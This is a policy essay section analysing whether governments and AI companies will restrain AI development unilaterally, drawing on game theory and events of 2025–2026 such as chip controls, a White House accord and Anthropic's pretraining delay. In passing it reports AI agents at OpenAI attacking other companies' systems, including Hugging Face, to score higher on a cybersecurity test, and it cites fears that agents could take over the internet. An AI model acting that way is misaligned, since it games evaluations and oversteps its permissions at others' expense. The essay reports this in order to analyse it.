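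Biological and anti-satellite weapons endangered the states that used or tested them. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" when he renounced biological weapons. But an uncontrolled superintelligence might destroy the state responsible for it, whereas an epidemic or a cloud of debris probably would not. This greater danger should make restraint more attractive to a state that recognises it. But a government can know a weapon is dangerous and still continue developing it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons after a fatal accident.

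Timing is another difference. Bidgood and Revill find that unilateral restraint is more promising once weapons development has levelled off, and when both sides are at a similar stage. AI is still improving fast, so a leader that held back now would give up gains it could expect soon. A follower might suspect, as Reagan did in 1985, that the leader had stopped only after getting what it needed.

A rival may also match a state's restraint too late. The Soviet Union took about a week to respond in 1991, but more than a year to accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and the United States took seven years to adopt a lasting moratorium on tests. In Gan's simulation, a rival catches up about 12 months after the leader stops completely. Only the 1991 response would have come within that time, and it came from a government that already trusted its rival and was running out of money.

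Five cases are also too few to establish a rule, and all are famous because a state announced its restraint. The list leaves out states that could have built a weapon and quietly chose not to. It also leaves out restraint that went badly, such as Britain's policy in the 1930s. Jervis writes that British leaders, anxious not to provoke a needless conflict, treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure state with limited grievances.

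When a state announces restraint, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it had a choice. In 2019 Russia said that it would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. The United States never joined this moratorium, and Russia ended it in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in the annex that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges that Russia may have held back because it lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles. Restraint by a state that trails in AI could raise the same doubt, because the state might simply be short of chips.

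## What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

Governments and companies can reveal which game they think they are in by what they do when they have a chance to slow a rival, everyone or only themselves. The fact that they race reveals little, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a deadlock.

### Washington's race

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, begins with the claim that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI. The plan recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems, but it does not treat the danger as a reason to slow down. It says the winner will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is much less than the power to disarm a nuclear rival.

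Chip policy also suggests that the US government has not always believed that coming second would be disastrous. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build it. But the decision may reflect Nvidia's influence more than officials' beliefs.

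In late 2026 the government tightened the controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Singapore newspaper The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that one of those laboratories, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

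If Moonshot is right, the rule could lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up, as slowing the follower's research did in Gan's simulation. The extra time makes restraint possible, but a government can instead use it to extend its lead, and Beijing cannot tell from the rule which the government intends.

### An accord on audits and a hotline

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The accord's title is misleading, because Trump signed an order the same day making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

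The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. None of this is legally binding, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making it so. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but the accord does not limit how fast each company develops AI. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* describes Trump's support for building more data centres.

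The government could have used the occasion to seek a common limit on speed, which no company can impose on its rivals, but it chose not to. That choice is consistent with deadlock, in which the government expects to gain more from speed than it fears losing. It is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma with China, in which the government would accept a limit on both countries but not on its own firms alone. To tell which applies, we would need to know how Washington would respond to a verifiable Chinese offer to slow down.

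Talks with China in the same month produced something much smaller. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed both. A hotline can keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Two governments that saw no shared danger would have little reason to want one. But a hotline carries only what the sender chooses to report, so it cannot reveal that a government is secretly speeding up, and neither government slowed its AI development to get it.

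### What China appears to want

Chinese policy in 2025 emphasised using AI widely more than reaching superintelligence first. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September, includes loss of control among the risks developers should prevent.

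These policies support the view of Rendall and colleagues that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China is less likely to exploit American restraint than Washington assumes. But a government short of the best chips would emphasise adoption whatever its long-term aims. A country that is behind also gives up little by calling for cooperation, since it would gain from a slower frontier. In November 2026 Amodei estimated that Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, which is close enough that Beijing could still decide to race.

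There was no visible pressure in China to stop. When the heads of the leading American companies endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that nobody in China was doing anything similar. Fudan University, in Shanghai, did publish an account of a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. According to this account, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making AI much safer. This is academic discussion and not government policy, but most American companies reason the same way.

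### Companies that slowed down

Companies have come closest to testing unilateral restraint, because some have slowed down. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

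OpenAI took both steps without waiting for anyone else. It seems to have acted because it feared what its own systems would do, so these are small examples of restraint being a company's best response even when its rivals race. Both steps were temporary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

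By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the complaint that these companies were asking the government to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. The request makes sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors could sign the same statement, so a signature is weak evidence of restraint.

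### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, and finally democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

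Amodei argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

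Elon Musk agreed publicly within about an hour, Altman that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within hours, then, a rival had promised to match the one unilateral step in the essay, which it could do without slowing down. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision has a real cost, but it does not limit the pace of research.

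David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the essay was a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt. He was demanding evidence of sincerity that is harder to fake than an endorsement of an essay, which an insincere company could give as easily as a sincere one.

Amodei also argued that the United States should slow down by no more than its lead over China, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This limit explains why Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. The further behind China is, the longer American companies can spend on safety. A Chinese official could just as reasonably read these proposals as a plan for permanent American superiority, in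 which case American restraint would do little to encourage China to match it.

### Six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

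Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic paused some model launches and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to work such as alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that all this came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company might be especially reluctant to alarm investors.

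Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so does work at every other company. The two assessments are compatible, since Amodei was describing how much one company gives up and the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive.

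Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wonders whether the company had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Reagan raised the same doubt about Gorbachev's test moratorium in 1985. Another reader thinks such a public claim, if false, would provoke an employee to expose it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if they can see the company's training plans and publish what they find.

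No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in training in the days after the essay, whereas in September a promise to admit evaluators brought a matching promise the same day. It is too early to conclude that no rival will match the delay, and OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons. Anthropic's delay is also not a good test of whether rivals will match restraint, because Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what they did. It is better evidence that a company can hold back briefly without losing its lead.

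Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices for a different reason, which is that they compete for recruits. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could spread evaluator access or better security, which help a company hire without slowing it much. It is less likely to spread long delays, because ambitious researchers may prefer the company with the most capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by competing to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race to superintelligence. He also says that even Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

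The second essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow frontier development overall. In a trust game, evaluators might be enough, because each company would hold back once it could see that the others had. Amodei also wants legal limits, which suggests that he expects some companies to race ahead even if they can see their rivals slowing down.

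### Should a company stop alone?

Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Other writers had argued in November about whether a company should stop anyway. Supporters of SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") want companies that fear catastrophe to stop at once and warn the public.

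Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes this in *Against SURA*. Alexander still wants a global pause. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He objects to companies stopping without either. Decker (2026) takes the same side in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker argues that a company needs a lead to afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, companies willing to take more risks would catch up.

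Alexander's fallback is a "Plan C". *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it as a plan in which careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals overtook them. The companies would race to enlarge their lead before exercising restraint within it.

Gan's formula for catch-up time gives a rough idea of what that exchange is worth. Suppose a leader is 36 months from dangerous capabilities and six months ahead of a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader doubles its speed and nothing else in the formula changes, it reaches those capabilities in 18 months. The time the follower would need to catch up grows from 12 months to about 17, so the leader gains about five months in which it could stop near the end, but loses 18 months before that. The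 follower also moves almost twice as fast, because it has more to learn from the leader. Late months are probably more useful for safety research, as Amodei's remark about 2023 implies, but here they would have to be more than three times as useful for the exchange to be worthwhile.

Buterin also objects that Plan C, despite its gentler tone, amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to reach superintelligence first. The objection is even stronger for states, because a rival government sees only that the leader is accelerating and cannot know whether the leader will slow down later or how it will use its power.

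In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In the version Irving describes, a company stops training frontier models but resumes if others do not follow. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and adapts that definition later if others want to join.

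An example shows how much the option to resume matters. A reader of StanislavKrym's post explains Anthropic's position by supposing that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent if a rival does. The example further assumes that the chance would rise to 95 percent if everyone paused, and that a trial pause nobody joined would slightly reduce Anthropic's lead and lower the chance to 78 percent.

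| Anthropic's choice | Chance of a good outcome if others follow | If they do not | Worth doing if the chance that others follow is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep building | – | 80% | – |
| Stop for good | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Pause, and resume if nobody follows | 95% | 78% | 12% |

Alexander's objection is strong against a permanent stop but weak against a trial pause, assuming both are equally likely to persuade others. That assumption may be wrong, because a company that gave up its business might shock governments into acting, while a trial pause might look like a publicity exercise.

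But if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a trial pause has an advantage, because the company can threaten to resume racing if its rival doesn't stop. This is the same threat as the grim trigger in the repeated RAND game, and a company that has stopped for good can't make it. The threat can work if nobody is likely to reach superintelligence during the trial. The case for a trial also has to rest mostly on the chance that rivals respond, since in Gan's simulation one firm's restraint achieved less than a third of what a common rule did.

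Irving disputes Alexander's game theory too. Irving thinks it is no easier to get companies to promise "we will pause if you do" than to get one of them to pause, because such a promise commits each company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals have done, which companies rarely do. This is a good point, but it also applies to Irving's own plan. A company on a trial pause must decide whether a rival's partial slowdown counts as following, and its investors will press it to decide that it does not. Unlike a company that has only promised to pause, though, it has already stopped and needs a reason to start again.

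Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they look, but insists that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. That claim is as much moral as strategic. The three ways restraint can hold do not test it, because they concern only whether a stop would last and what rivals would do.

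A state could run the same kind of trial, but it would lose more by it. Under Gan's formula, a country that halted completely for three months would see a six-month lead shrink to about three and a half months. It could resume before its rival caught up, but the rival government would have little time to notice the pause, believe it was real and change its own policy.

### Is the fear of losing control growing?

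If those leading AI development feared losing control of it enough, they might hold back without waiting for others to do the same. Recent polls show that the American public is worried. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

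Neither figure shows a trend. The Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans the same question for several years, found that the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. The question covers concerns about jobs, privacy and much else, not only loss of control. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Public opinion may therefore push Washington toward restraint but not Beijing.

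Surveys of experts do not show rising fear either. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer to its main question was 5 percent both times. Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. They also measure only how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, and a state's choice also depends on whether it considers catastrophe worse than defeat.

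The best evidence of a real change comes from the heads of AI companies. In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei said only that they favoured a pause if everyone joined. By September four of the most powerful people in the industry had endorsed a slower pace, and by the end of November two companies had accepted some delay. But they may have had motives other than fear of losing control. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, as Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI at the time.

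The evidence is weaker for the people who decide government policy. Members of Congress urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the threat from AI, but the White House settled for voluntary audits a few weeks later. There are no polls of Trump or Xi on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. The claim that decision-makers see losing control as increasingly harmful is plausible for companies, partly true of Congress, and unproven for Trump's and Xi's governments, whose choices matter most.

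### States are not single players

This evidence raises an objection to models with one player per state. In 2026, the US president wanted to win the race, some legislators wanted to slow down, a chip company wanted to sell to China, and an AI company wanted to stop such sales. A government's choice to race may therefore reflect who had the most influence that month rather than what the country stands to gain, which makes the H200 decision hard to interpret.

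Elections make promises less reliable. In the RAND example with a *c* of 3, a state held back only if it was at least 53 percent sure that its rival would too. Suppose China thinks the present American government is 80 percent likely to keep a pause, but also sees a 40 percent chance that a successor will take over and race. The chance that the pause lasts is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, so China races even though it trusts the present government enough to hold back.

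Domestic politics can also make a promise stronger. A president can drop a voluntary accord in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law, and courts and auditors can expose a company that ignores it. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and with the groups at home whose consent they need. If chip makers and AI companies can block any limit on speed, the two governments may fail to agree on a pause even if both leaders want one.

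China's leaders face no competitive elections, so a new party will not replace them and cancel their promises. But a small group can reverse a policy with little warning, and outsiders see much less of its internal disagreements. Chinese companies and local governments also have their own interests in building data centres and models, whatever the central government has signed.

Divisions within a state can sometimes favour restraint. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the November elections and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Congress could slow American companies because voters demanded it, without considering China. The limit would last as long as voters cared more about the danger, or about jobs and electricity bills, than about falling behind.
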